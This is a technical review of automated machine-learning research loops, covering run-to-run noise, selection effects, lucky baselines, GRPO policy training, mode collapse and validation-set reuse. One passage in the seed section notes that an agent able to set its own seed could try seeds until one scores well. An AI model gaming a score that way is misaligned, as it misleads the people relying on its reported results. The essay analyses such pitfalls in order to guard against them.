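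Taking more training steps is often the easiest way for a model to learn more in five minutes. An engineer who ran autoresearch overnight and wrote about it for the technology publisher O'Reilly kept nine of 40 experiments. The biggest improvement came from halving the batch size, because more steps then fitted into the budget. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes another search loop on this task, which reached 0.9696 bits per byte. The first lesson in its agent's notes is that more steps beat a larger model at this budget.

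The best script in that search took about 2,720 steps, while the unchanged script of an autoresearch port takes 20 on an Apple M4 Mac mini. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) tested single changes on that machine, with repeated runs and no agent. Halving the depth setting, which also narrows the model in this port, improved the score by lowering it 0.353. On an H100, Karpathy's agent had improved the score by increasing the depth from eight layers to nine. Both results can be right, because a larger model has little time to benefit from its size in 20 steps.

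Making the code faster has the same effect as allowing more training time. *Aster* (2026) reports a search loop that cut the record in the GPT-2 speed contest from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining GPU kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, and avoiding unnecessary recomputation. Under a fixed time limit, the same speedup would allow 1.7 percent more steps and a slightly lower loss without changing the training recipe. Some of these gains exist only on certain chips. Tian and Yang, who trained a policy on this contest using A100s, had to tell it to avoid 8-bit floating-point code, which the A100 has no hardware to speed up.

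A score that counts training steps instead of seconds doesn't depend on how fast the code runs. In a task from *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), a search loop tries to reach a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible, starting from 3,325 steps. An agent could lower the count by doing more computation in each step, so the task fixes the batch size and architecture and allows only one forward pass per step.

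### The claim that score order is capability order

Jain and colleagues claim much more for the fixed budget. They state in Proposition 1 that on identical hardware the ordering of two scores reflects "a genuine capability difference, not an artefact of different iteration counts". They give no proof, and the proposition is false as written.

Under a fixed time limit, the number of iterations can vary. If two scripts do the same calculations but one has faster kernels, the faster one scores better only because it completes more iterations. It does produce a better model in five minutes, but the ranking depends on the machine and the time limit. Recipes A and B above, for example, would swap places at nine minutes.

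The reply doesn't account for random variation between runs. The paper's own formulation includes "stochastic training dynamics", so two runs of the same script can get different scores, and under the proposition that would count as a difference in capability. Zanolini and Le effectively tested this by renaming a variable in the training script, which changes no computation, and comparing 20 runs of the renamed script with 20 fresh runs of the original. The renamed script scored better in 8 of the 20 pairs.

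On a given machine, with a given budget and validation text, the script with the lower *expected* score produces the better model on average. A single run of each script gives only noisy evidence of which script that is.

### How large is the luck?

The *random seed* is the number that starts a script's random-number generator. It determines the model's initial weights and, in many scripts, the order of the data. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) repeatedly trained a 163-million-parameter GPT-2-style model on eight A100s, with each run taking about three and a half hours. Two runs with the same seed, on different machines and more than a month apart, produced identical weights. Three runs with different seeds ended at losses of 3.692, 3.673 and 3.654 nats per token. Gradient clipping, one of the changes Thomas had been testing, had improved the loss by 0.014, which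 is less than the difference between any two of those three losses.

Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't make the comparison between two scripts fair. An edit that adds parameters draws extra random numbers, which changes everything drawn afterwards, so the scripts' scores can still differ by chance. If the script sets its own seed, an agent can also try seeds until one scores well. Zanolini and Le describe a public contest on quantum circuits in which the test inputs depended on a number that contestants could pick. In 19 of 400 accepted entries, the contestant had only searched for a number that gave a better score.

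The size of the noise varies a lot between set-ups:

- The steadiest runs come from Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest for very small language models. Each run trains for ten minutes on eight H100s. andrewbaggio1, in *Record*, reports a standard deviation of 0.0003 bits per byte over three seeds, and three closely related entries range from 0.0006 to 0.0010.
- *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) pools repeated runs of 16 configurations of a small language model and gets 0.0036 nats, or about 0.0012 bits per byte at 4.5 bytes per token.
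- Thomas's three seeds have a sample standard deviation of 0.019 nats, or about 0.006 bits per byte on the same assumption.
- On the Mac mini, Zanolini and Le measured 0.011 to 0.019 bits per byte for the unchanged script.

The last figure is for a version of autoresearch itself, but a 20-step run is a poor guide to a 2,700-step run. There seems to be no published study of how the original H100 script's score varies across seeds. Ten runs would take about an hour and give a usable estimate.

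The choice of validation text adds a subtler kind of luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024) found that across repeated training runs, image classifiers' accuracy varied noticeably on a given test set but very little on the wider distribution from which the test images came. So a run that scores best on one set of images may have no lead on a new set. Autoresearch averages over about 21 million tokens, which should make this effect smaller, but nobody has shown how far Jordan's result for images carries over to text. Reusing the same text for hundreds of decisions adds a separate bias.

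### The best of 126 tries

Picking the best of many noisy scores gives a result that is too good on average. This is the *selection effect*. Suppose that $N$ scripts are equally good and script $i$ scores $\mu + sZ_i$, where $\mu$ is their true value, $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise and the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. Since lower scores are better, the best one averages $\mu - s\kappa_N$, where $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normals. For any $t > 0$,

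$$e^{t\kappa_N} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t \max_i Z_i}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ_i}\right] = N e^{t^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest term can't exceed the sum of all of them. Taking logarithms gives $\kappa_N \le (\ln N)/t + t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$, so

$$\kappa_N \le \sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

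This upper bound is loose for small $N$. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives an expected maximum of 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16, where the formula gives 1.67 and 2.35. For 126 candidates, the expected maximum is 2.59 and the formula gives 3.11.

At $s = 0.0008$, towards the upper end of the Parameter Golf range, the best of 126 equally good experiments would look about 0.0021 better than its true value. Karpathy's longer H100 session had 126 experiments and a gain of 0.028, so luck on this scale would explain about 7 percent of the gain. But the 23 accepted edits gained only 0.0012 each on average. Many of these gains are no larger than luck could produce, and one run can't show which edits helped.

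The conclusion depends on the noise figure, which comes from a different set-up. For luck alone to produce the full 0.028, $s$ would have to be about 0.011, the low end of what Zanolini and Le found on the Mac.

A second check doesn't need the noise figure. If every edit were useless, the $k$-th run would be the best so far, and be kept, with probability $1/k$. Adding up $1/k$ from 2 to 126 gives 4.4, so the loop would keep four or five edits on average. Karpathy's loop kept 23, which is more than chance would explain.

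### Lucky runs become the baseline

Autoresearch compares each new edit's score with the current script's stored score and never re-runs that script. Suppose the current script truly averages 0.9800 but had a lucky run of 0.9785. An edit that improves it by 0.0010 would average 0.9790. With noise of 0.0008, the edit would beat the stored score only 27 percent of the time, but it would beat a fresh run of the current script 81 percent of the time. The lucky score remains the one to beat until a later edit scores lower. The edit that earned it also stays in the script, even if it had no effect or made training slightly worse.

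Hu and Tang call this lock-in. They studied search loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, so the evidence is not about training scripts. With 16 test questions, gains over an already selected instruction were overstated by 5.2 percentage points, while their model for fresh questions implied an overstatement of 9.7 points. An already selected instruction that was hard to beat because it had scored well by luck would produce this pattern, but they did not isolate the cause.

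Something similar may have happened on the autoresearch task. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) started plain autoresearch from a script that their own team of agents had already improved, and it accepted no edits in 100 experiments. If the edits had been harmless, at least one of the 100 would almost certainly have beaten an average run of that script. So either nearly all the edits made the script worse, or its stored score was better than its average by chance. Their own search loop found seven further improvements, so the script could still be improved.

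### Averaging in policy training

Policy training uses the same noisy scores but doesn't have to store them. If the noise in a score averages zero for every edit, it adds nothing to the policy gradient in expectation. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise's typical contribution by the square root of the number of samples, a factor of about 11 for a batch of 128. A useless edit that gets a lucky score becomes slightly more probable, but if the policy proposes it again, an ordinary score won't reinforce it further.

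In the pretraining task of Si and colleagues, noise of 0.0036 nats would change the reward by only about a thousandth as much as a crash would. But when every idea in a group runs and all are about equally good, the differences in reward are nearly all noise. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which makes the advantages as large as those from real differences. The resulting updates cancel over many groups, but they waste samples and make the policy drift at random.

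The selection effect returns when a system keeps records of past scores. In Tian and Yang's design, a lucky run can earn the bonus for beating every stored script, and it can also become an example in later prompts. Jain and colleagues' design always edits the best script on record, so it carries lucky scores forward, as autoresearch does.

A bonus for beating a record also favours noisy recipes, because the noisier of two recipes with the same average sets more records. A reward that is linear in the score gives both the same expected reward. On the Mac, halving both the batch and the depth raised the standard deviation of the score from 0.011 for the unchanged script to 0.112.

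### What it costs to tell luck from progress

The obvious remedy is to run each script several times. With $m$ runs of the edit and $m$ fresh runs of the current script, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/m}$. For a gain $g$ to equal two standard errors,

$$m = \frac{8s^2}{g^2}$$

If the run-to-run standard deviation is $s = 0.0008$, detecting the average accepted gain of 0.0012 with a two-standard-error test takes about four runs with the edit and four without. Each edit then needs 40 minutes of training instead of five, so a night covers about 12 edits instead of 100. A true gain of exactly 0.0012 would still pass the test only about half the time. A gain of 0.0004 would need 32 runs with the edit and 32 without.

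Setting a minimum improvement requires no extra compute, but it discards real gains. With a minimum of 0.002 and one fresh run each for the code with and without the edit, a useless edit passes about 4 percent of the time, and an edit with a true gain of 0.0012 passes about 24 percent of the time.

Re-running the current script for every comparison doubles the number of runs, but it means that new edits no longer have to beat a lucky old score. Without a margin, though, each useless edit has an even chance of winning, so about 62 of 125 would pass instead of four or five. The comparison therefore needs a margin as well. Zanolini and Le use three runs a side and a margin of 0.031 for the noisy Mac set-up. None of six pooled tests of the renamed variable passed. They also measure the size of an accepted gain on fresh runs, so a rejected edit takes six runs and an accepted one takes twelve.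 In their simulated contest, gains measured on the runs that decided acceptance added up to more than twice the true gains.

Search loops can save compute by repeating only runs with close results. Gao and colleagues first measured the noise and require a second seed when an improvement is within that noise. Repeating each of Karpathy's 23 accepted edits once would have added 18 percent to the session. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) judges each run on one seed and re-runs the best result on new seeds before crediting it.

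Public speed contests use stricter checks. *Prime Agent* (2026), which compares search loops on a version of the GPT-2 contest that counts steps, verifies each record by averaging eight seeds. Parameter Golf contestants report three-seed means, and some add Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose spreads may differ. They also treat 0.0006 bits per byte as the smallest meaningful gain. At $s = 0.0008$, that is less than one standard error of the difference between two three-seed means, so a change with no effect would reach it about 18 percent of the time. andrewbaggio1's lead of 0.0025 over the top-ranked entry is nearly four standard errors and unlikely to be luck, but the 0.0009 lead over the entry it builds on is only 1.4 standard errors.

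These tests also assume that contestants post all their runs. Zanolini and Le point out that contestants in the GPT-2 speed contest choose how many runs to make and which logs to submit. They also cite Mengye Ren's *Outerloop*, which re-ran unchanged code 693 times on a benchmark modelled on that contest. *Outerloop* estimates that a one-seed check with the benchmark's minimum gain of 64 steps would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

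Stricter acceptance rules don't always give a better final result. Across 30 repeated searches in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a rule that corrected for the number of comparisons gained 2.35 percentage points on average, while taking the best candidate gained 7.04. The paper's own rule, REUSE, gained 7.02, so a cautious rule doesn't have to give up that much improvement. Hu and Tang found that none of the stricter rules they tested beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

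Checking a session's total gain takes much less compute than checking each of its edits. Running the first and last scripts eight times each would take 80 minutes on one GPU. At $s = 0.0008$, the standard error of the difference would be 0.0004, much smaller than the claimed gain of 0.028.

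## Does training on this reward produce better ideas, or only safer ones?

For language-model pretraining, the evidence so far suggests that training on this reward produces only safer ideas. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to propose changes to a GPT-2 training script. Its average reward rose by 27 percent, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. On Kaggle-style tasks, however, policy training has also raised the best scores, most clearly for a small model that at first often failed to write a working script.

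### A higher average and the same best idea

The policy always received the same prompt, which contained the unmodified training script and asked for an idea to improve it. The policy reasoned at length and then described an idea, and only the description went to the model that wrote the code. That model drafted ten versions of the change in parallel and had up to two chances to repair a version that could not be applied to the script. The system ran the first version that could be applied.

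Each batch of 128 ideas led to one GRPO update, which the paper calls an epoch. Over 68 epochs the policy proposed about 8,700 ideas. Each idea that ran took 25 minutes on eight GPUs, so the experiment needed up to 29,000 GPU-hours.

The mean reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, while the highest reward in each batch fluctuated with no clear trend. A second policy's task was to improve the code that fine-tunes a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths questions, and its reward was validation accuracy. The mean rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 epochs of 256 ideas each, but the maximum again did not rise.

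Meanwhile the GPT-2 policy's proposals narrowed, known as *mode collapse*. Two ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end. One was to replace RMSNorm with LayerNorm, a similar way of rescaling the signals inside the network. The other was to evaluate an exponential moving average of the model's weights instead of the final weights. Both take only a few lines of code.

The policy's reasoning also became much shorter, although its ideas stayed about the same length. Reinforcement learning on maths usually makes a model's reasoning longer. Si and colleagues found that, among ideas from the first 20 epochs, the 30 percent with the longest reasoning were less likely to run than the 30 percent with the shortest. They hypothesize that long reasoning leads to complicated ideas, which crash more, so the reward teaches the policy to reason less.

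This narrowing can reduce the chance of finding a breakthrough. If 1 percent of ideas outside the two favourites are breakthroughs, the first batch, with 77 ideas outside the favourites, has a 54 percent chance of containing at least one breakthrough, compared with 9 percent for the last batch, which has only nine such ideas.

The maximum didn't visibly fall, though, perhaps partly because weight averaging is a good idea. The best recipes that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found in the group's search loop all include it. The policy had settled on a useful technique but kept proposing it for the same unmodified script.

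### How much of the rise comes from fewer crashes?

Fewer crashes could explain the whole rise in mean reward. Crashes earn 0, so if every idea that ran had earned exactly the baseline's 0.307, the mean reward would match its first value at an execution rate of 63 percent and its last value at 80 percent.

The paper's published figures don't settle the question, because they give execution rates only for the ideas with the longest and shortest reasoning, not for whole batches. A starting execution rate of 63 percent is plausible, because between 42 and 78 percent of other models' ideas ran when GPT-5 wrote the code. Si and colleagues have released their execution records, so counting the failures in each epoch should provide the answer.

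The best loss in the paper, 3.141, earns only 0.011 more reward than the baseline. If every successful idea in the last batch had matched it, that would have added about 0.009 to the batch's mean reward. The mean rose by 0.052, so ideas that beat the baseline can account for at most about a sixth of the rise. The rest must come from fewer crashes or from fewer ideas that ran but made the model worse.

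Those two causes are harder to separate. In the search loop, GPT-5's ideas for new algorithms had an average loss of 3.894 when they ran, or a reward of roughly 0.257. If the untrained policy's working ideas were that poor, its execution rate would have started at about 76 percent. An increase from there to 80 percent would explain only about a quarter of the rise in reward. The rest would have come from dropping harmful ideas, and either change means the policy learned to avoid bad results.

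The paper also describes the change as a fall in average validation loss from 5.150 to 4.066. Those numbers are the reciprocals of the two mean rewards, so they include the zeros for failed runs. Reading 4.066 as the average loss of the working scripts would make those scripts look far worse than the baseline, which had a loss of 3.255.

The ceiling argument doesn't apply to the maths task. Some recipes exceeded 60 percent accuracy, so better ideas could have raised the mean much more. Still, execution rates of 53 and 71 percent would again account for both means if every working idea had scored the baseline accuracy of 48 percent.

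### What search found in the same environments

Si and colleagues ran their search loop on both tasks, keeping the models fixed. After the first round, they generated part of each new batch by combining or varying ideas that had beaten the baseline. For the rest, they prompted the model with a random sample of earlier ideas and instructed it to produce something different. The two parts were equal at first, and the share based on successful ideas then grew.

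On the maths task, the search raised validation accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached this in its second round by replacing GRPO's objective with a plain policy gradient and tuning the settings. The best student in a Stanford course that used the same task reached 68.8 percent. The paper's accuracies for individual recipes are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a validation set of 500 questions. If so, Claude's recipe got 107 more questions right than the baseline and three more than the best student's.

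On the GPT-2 task, the best recipe reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline and 2.1 for the best human entry in the public contest. Claude Opus 4.5, which found the 19.7-minute recipe in round nine, was the only model that kept improving as the search went on. The other two levelled off early.

The search tried 800 ideas per model on this task, less than a tenth as many as policy training did. But the search used much stronger models, and the study didn't include a search with Qwen3-30B, so the comparison doesn't show whether search is the better method.

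Search has one clear structural advantage because it can build on earlier results. When GPT-5 sampled the same number of ideas without access to earlier ones, its best result trailed the search's best from the first round of feedback onwards. The winning Opus recipe combines a wider feed-forward layer, extra skip connections, a new learning-rate schedule, weight averaging and several other changes. The trained policy's prompt never included its earlier successes, so the policy would have had to propose such a combination all at once.

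The search results also show why the average is a poor guide to the best idea. Si and colleagues used a language model to sort the ideas into those that change existing settings and those that change the algorithm.

| Model (fixed weights) | Settings: average loss | Settings: best loss | Algorithm: average loss | Algorithm: best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
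| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

For all three models, changes to the algorithm scored worse on average than changes to settings, but for two of the three they produced the best result. Training GPT-5 to maximise its average reward would push it towards changing settings, and it would stop proposing the algorithm changes that gave its best score.

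### Attempts to stop the collapse

Si and colleagues report three remedies, all tested on the maths task and stopped early because none gave clear gains.

They first added randomly chosen ideas and results from the previous epoch to the prompt. This brings policy training closer to search, but the early epochs showed no significant improvement.

Next they added a bonus for longer output. This kept the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward stopped rising. The bonus was probably too large. It could reach 0.3, more than the policy's average accuracy reward of 0.253 at the start, and writing more words is easier than finding a better algorithm.

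The last attempt penalised ideas for similarity to the previous epoch's ideas, measured by the share of tokens they had in common. Similarity stayed steady and the reward rose, though not markedly faster than in the main run. A policy can avoid much of this penalty by describing the same idea, such as weight averaging, in new words each time.

These trials were short and none changed the reward for a crash, so they are weak evidence about what a better-designed remedy could do. Si and colleagues see a parallel in research on maths problems, where reinforcement learning can raise the share of correct answers without raising the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct.

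### A small model that improved its best results

Yang and colleagues also trained policies and report a more encouraging result. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each of 12 Kaggle tasks, which took one to three days per task on eight A100 GPUs. They then sampled 128 scripts from each trained policy and reported the best score. They compared these scores with those of much larger models from 2024, which had fixed weights and searched for solutions with the AIDE program for 24 hours, or 100 hours for GPT-4o.

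The paper reports that the trained model did best on 8 of the 12 tasks. Its results table shows only seven, because Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than the trained model on one of the tabular tasks, 0.939 against 0.913. The trained model improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22 percent, but results varied widely between tasks. On leaf classification, it cut the log loss from 0.436 to 0.124. On matching patent phrases, it scored 0.527, below Claude's 0.805.

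The comparison favours the trained model, which was trained on scores from the test grader and had the best of its 128 scripts selected by the same grader, while the prompted agents had to choose a submission without seeing test scores. Some of the trained model's lead also comes from reliability. On one tabular task, Claude averaged 0.645 over three runs with a standard error of 0.315, which is consistent with two runs near 0.96 and one near 0.02. The trained model's 0.951 is far above Claude's average but slightly below what Claude seems to have scored when its script worked.

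The cleaner comparison is with the same 3-billion-parameter model before training. Using AIDE's search without weight updates, Qwen2.5-3B did worse than the trained version on all 12 tasks, often by a wide margin. It scored 0.027 on the tweet task, compared with 0.596 after training. Choosing the best of 128 scripts can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so training the weights helped this model find better solutions.

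The maximum most likely rose here and not for Qwen3-30B because the model here failed more often at the start. Yang and colleagues required only one valid script in 128 for a task to qualify. Suppose a policy goes from two valid scripts per batch to 115, with no change in the quality of those that run. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score rises from 0.56 to about 2.55 standard deviations above the mean, only because there are more draws. For Qwen3-30B, an increase from 63 to 80 percent would raise the number of valid ideas from about 81 to 102. That raises the expected best score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and a narrower range of ideas could easily cancel that gain.

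Making scripts more reliable therefore also improves the best script when few scripts work, but it helps very little once most of them do.

Including the prompts that asked for a revision of an earlier script also improved final scores on 10 of the 12 tasks, with an average gain of 8 percent over always starting from scratch.

### What the 19.2 and 85.7 percent margins mean

Both of Tian and Yang's headline margins compare the policy trained with their time penalty to another trained policy, not to an untrained model. On MLE-Bench, the comparison policy was rewarded only for its score. In the GPT-2 speed contest, the comparison policy's reward already favored speed, because scripts that reached the target loss received a higher reward the sooner they finished.

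The 19.2 percent figure is an average of relative improvements on MLE-Bench tasks. There were 22 tasks with three repetitions each, and the improvement on each task was calculated from the mean score that the policy's scripts had reached by the end of a fixed time budget. The average leaves out the highest and lowest improvements and covers the other 20. Because it is based on mean scores, it doesn't show that the best script was 19.2 percent better.

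In the paper's example, the task was to identify the author of a horror story. The comparison policy trained gradient-boosted trees for 13 seconds and got a log loss of 0.727. The policy with the time penalty used logistic regression on word counts and got a better log loss, 0.469, in 5 seconds.

The 85.7 percent figure is easier to misunderstand because it compares how far each policy got below the target loss of 3.28 in the GPT-2 speed contest. Margins of 0.007 and 0.013, for example, would differ by 85.7 percent, but the losses would be 3.273 and 3.267, which differ by less than 0.2 percent. The experiment had two repetitions of ten training steps each, so the evidence is thin.

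It is also unclear how much the weight updates contributed. Both policies worked from a store of earlier scripts, which on the GPT-2 task began with past human entries to the contest. The two systems ranked these scripts by different rules, so their policies had different scripts to improve. A difference in results could come from this selection, which is a form of search, as well as from training. A separate frontier model, GPT 5.6 Terra, wrote all the code on the GPT-2 task. Running the same system with the small policy's weights frozen would show how much the training added.

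### Training on many situations

Qwen3-30B was trained on a single prompt, so one reliable answer was enough to earn a good reward. Two other systems train the policy on a wide range of situations.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, turn every script the policy runs into a new training prompt. A failed script becomes a debugging exercise that includes its error message, and a working script becomes an exercise in beating its score. The reward depends on $s$, the share of human competitors that the submission outranks:

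$$R = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - s_p}{1 - s_p}\right)$$

Here $s_p$ is the score of the script the policy started from, or 0 if that script failed or there was none, and $\alpha$ sets how much improvement counts. An invalid submission earns 0. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

With $\alpha = 0.5$, resubmitting a starting script that beats 60 percent of competitors earns 0.30. Improving it to beat 80 percent earns 0.40 for the score and 0.25 for closing half of the remaining gap, for a total of 0.65. By the break-even formula, the policy should attempt this improvement even at a 54 percent risk of a crash. With the reciprocal reward on the GPT-2 task, a 3.5 percent risk cancelled out the best known improvement. Much of this difference comes from the tasks, since a leaderboard rank has far more room to improve than a well-tuned validation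 loss.

The system also ranks prompts to decide which ones get compute. A prompt's priority is the standard deviation of its latest group of rewards multiplied by the room left for improvement, $1 - \mu$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward. If every attempt fails, the standard deviation is zero and the prompt gets a low priority. If half the attempts fail and half earn 0.8, the priority is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, provided the system's cap on the standard deviation doesn't apply. This avoids groups that give GRPO no training signal. But the ranking doesn't distinguish between a prompt where ideas differ in quality and one where getting working code depends on chance.

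The resulting 30-billion-parameter model produced a valid submission on every task in MLE-Bench's Lite set. Cai and colleagues report that its medal rate was 24.25 percent higher than before training and 12.13 percent higher than that of DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger open model. A medal requires a high place on the human leaderboard, so these gains can't come only from replacing crashes with mediocre submissions.

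*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses how long the scripts take to run. On ordinary tasks, one run took nearly 200 seconds on average. Their system, SandMLE, uses language models to invent small tasks with 50 to 200 data samples, which cut the average to under 15 seconds. Shrinking real datasets instead would have changed the test sets, so results could no longer be compared with the human leaderboards.

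One model extracts the structure of a real task and moves it to a new subject, for example from classifying animals to grading road damage. It also invents a hidden rule that links the data to the labels, such as that the proportion of edge pixels in an image determines how severe the damage is. Other models write the code that generates the data, build the scoring program and write the task description. The system trains several simple and advanced solutions, and their scores serve as milestones. The policy earns credit for reaching each milestone, so it gets useful feedback before it finds an excellent solution.

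Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO and tested them on real competitions. The models won medals on 20.3 to 66.9 percent more tasks than models that had only learned to imitate example solutions. These gains are relative, so going from three medals to five on a set of 22 tasks would be a gain of 67 percent. The models also improved inside agent programs not used in training, by up to 32.4 percent on a score based on human rankings.

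The single-task experiments don't show whether a policy learned anything general, because Yang and colleagues tested each policy on the task it had trained on. It could have succeeded by memorising one good script. A policy that does better on real competitions after practising on invented ones must have learned something more general. That could still be a cautious habit that wins medals on these tasks, such as using gradient-boosted trees on every tabular dataset.

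### Rewarding the best idea in a batch

If the aim is one excellent script, training could reward the maximum directly. Let $M$ be the highest reward in a batch of $n$ ideas, and let $M_{-i}$ be the highest reward without idea $i$. The gradient of the expected maximum is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[M] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} (M - M_{-i})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s)\right]$$

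$M_{-i}$ works as a baseline because it doesn't depend on idea $i$. Each idea gets credit for how much it raised the maximum. In a batch with one record-setting idea at 0.318, about a hundred ideas near 0.307 and some crashes, the record-setting idea gets a credit of 0.011 and everything else gets 0. Since a crash gets the same credit as an ordinary success, training doesn't discourage risky ideas.

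The drawback is that the policy learns from only one idea in 128. When all the ideas are about equally good, that one wins just by luck. A policy that rarely writes working code would also learn very slowly.

A compromise is to maximise

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

For small $\beta$ this is close to the average reward, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the highest reward the policy can reach. With $\beta = 62$, the record idea counts twice as much as a baseline idea, so it is worth trying unless its risk of crashing exceeds about 50 percent. Luck matters less than with the pure maximum, because run-to-run noise of 0.0036 nats (the figure for small language models in the previous section) would typically change an idea's weight by only about 2 percent.

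Such objectives suit *test-time* reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the problem it is meant to solve and the goal is a solution rather than a trained model. Tian and Yang cite one 2026 paper in this area, *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, as an example of self-improvement loops for discovery. The GPT-2 experiment by Si and colleagues also sought a single breakthrough on a single problem, but it used standard GRPO, which trains the policy to increase its average reward.

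## Does reusing one validation set inflate the scores?

In search loops, reusing one validation set has usually inflated scores only slightly, provided the set is large and the agent sees only scores. Small validation sets carry more risk. Nobody seems to have measured the inflation for policies trained on the reward.

An agent repeatedly changes its script in response to validation scores. After a few hundred rounds, the script may contain choices that suit only that validation sample. This is *adaptive* reuse, because each new script depends on earlier scores from the same data, and the field that studies it is called adaptive data analysis. Testing the same trained model on a holdout, which is data the loop never used, can expose the problem. If the model does worse there, the difference is the *holdout gap*. Both scores come from one training run, so the gap doesn't reveal a lucky random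 seed, which is a separate problem.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* separates adaptive dependence, which comes only from reusing validation data, from two other reasons why a search loop accepts useless edits: it picks the best of several candidates, and it tests many times. Both would happen even if every round used fresh validation data.

### What a few hundred scores can give away

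*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a prediction contest with hidden yes-or-no labels. The contestant submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50 percent, and submits their majority vote. On average, the kept lists agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages.

If the scores are computed from 4,000 labels, the vote would get about 57 percent of them right after 400 random lists. The best single list would get only about 52 percent right, which is the ordinary selection effect. On any other labels, the vote would be right half the time. The inflation grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ labels.

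An agent that edits a training script controls individual predictions much less directly than this contestant does. But the attack shows that ordinary error bars can be badly wrong when someone uses earlier scores to choose the next submission.

### Counting the possible histories

For one model chosen without looking at the validation data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of its score. If each example's loss lies between 0 and 1, then

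$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat R - R| > \varepsilon\,\right] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss on $n$ independent validation examples and $R$ is the average over the whole distribution they came from. For $M$ models fixed in advance, the chance that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $M$ times as large. This is the *union bound*. Setting that chance to $\delta$ gives

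$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 5,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 1.9 percentage points for one model and 2.9 for a hundred.

The union bound still holds for an adaptive agent if $M$ counts every possible sequence of answers from the evaluator. Each sequence would lead the agent to a particular script, regardless of the real validation data. The set of models the agent could produce is therefore fixed in advance, even though the agent's actual choices depend on the answers it receives.

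An accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so a hundred scores allow $5{,}001^{100}$ sequences. This makes $M$ so large that $\varepsilon$ rises to 29 points. The guarantee still holds, but it is too loose to be useful. To get a tighter one, the evaluator has to give the agent less information.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism does this for a contest leaderboard:

1. Set the best loss so far to infinity and choose a step size $\eta$.
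2. Compute the loss of each new submission on the validation data.
3. If it beats the best so far by more than $\eta$, round it to a multiple of $\eta$, publish it and make it the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, the published number can change only about $1/\eta$ times. The rounds in which it changed and its new values determine the whole history, so if $M$ is the number of possible histories, $\ln M$ is at most about $(1/\eta)\ln(k/\eta)$. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions $k$. A larger step $\eta$ allows fewer histories but lets the published best score lag further behind the true one. The best choice of $\eta$ gives an error of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, whereas the attack can cause an error of about $\sqrt{k/n}$ on a leaderboard that publishes every score.

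The guarantee covers only the best score so far. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) justifies this by a "leaderboard principle" that a researcher only cares whether a model improved on the previous best. Under a standard computational hardness assumption, no efficient method can give accurate answers about every submission for many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen models.

Choosing $\eta$ in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that computes the step from the submissions. The step is the standard deviation of the per-example differences in loss between two submissions, divided by $\sqrt n$. On 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest, this version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's leaderboard, which had shown little overfitting anyway.

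Autoresearch's rule for keeping edits resembles a Ladder with a step of zero, except that its agent also sees the exact scores of rejected edits. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse often does little harm because analysts effectively simulate the Ladder, using the data only to check whether their latest attempt is well above the previous best. If agents do the same, hiding the exact scores should do little to hurt their results.

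### Eight tasks with Claude agents

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether reusing a validation set inflates scores in search loops. For up to several hundred rounds, a Claude Opus agent edited a training script, trained a model and received a validation score. Its instructions followed the autoresearch pattern. The evaluator also scored the models on a holdout set that no agent could see. On all eight datasets, the validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout.

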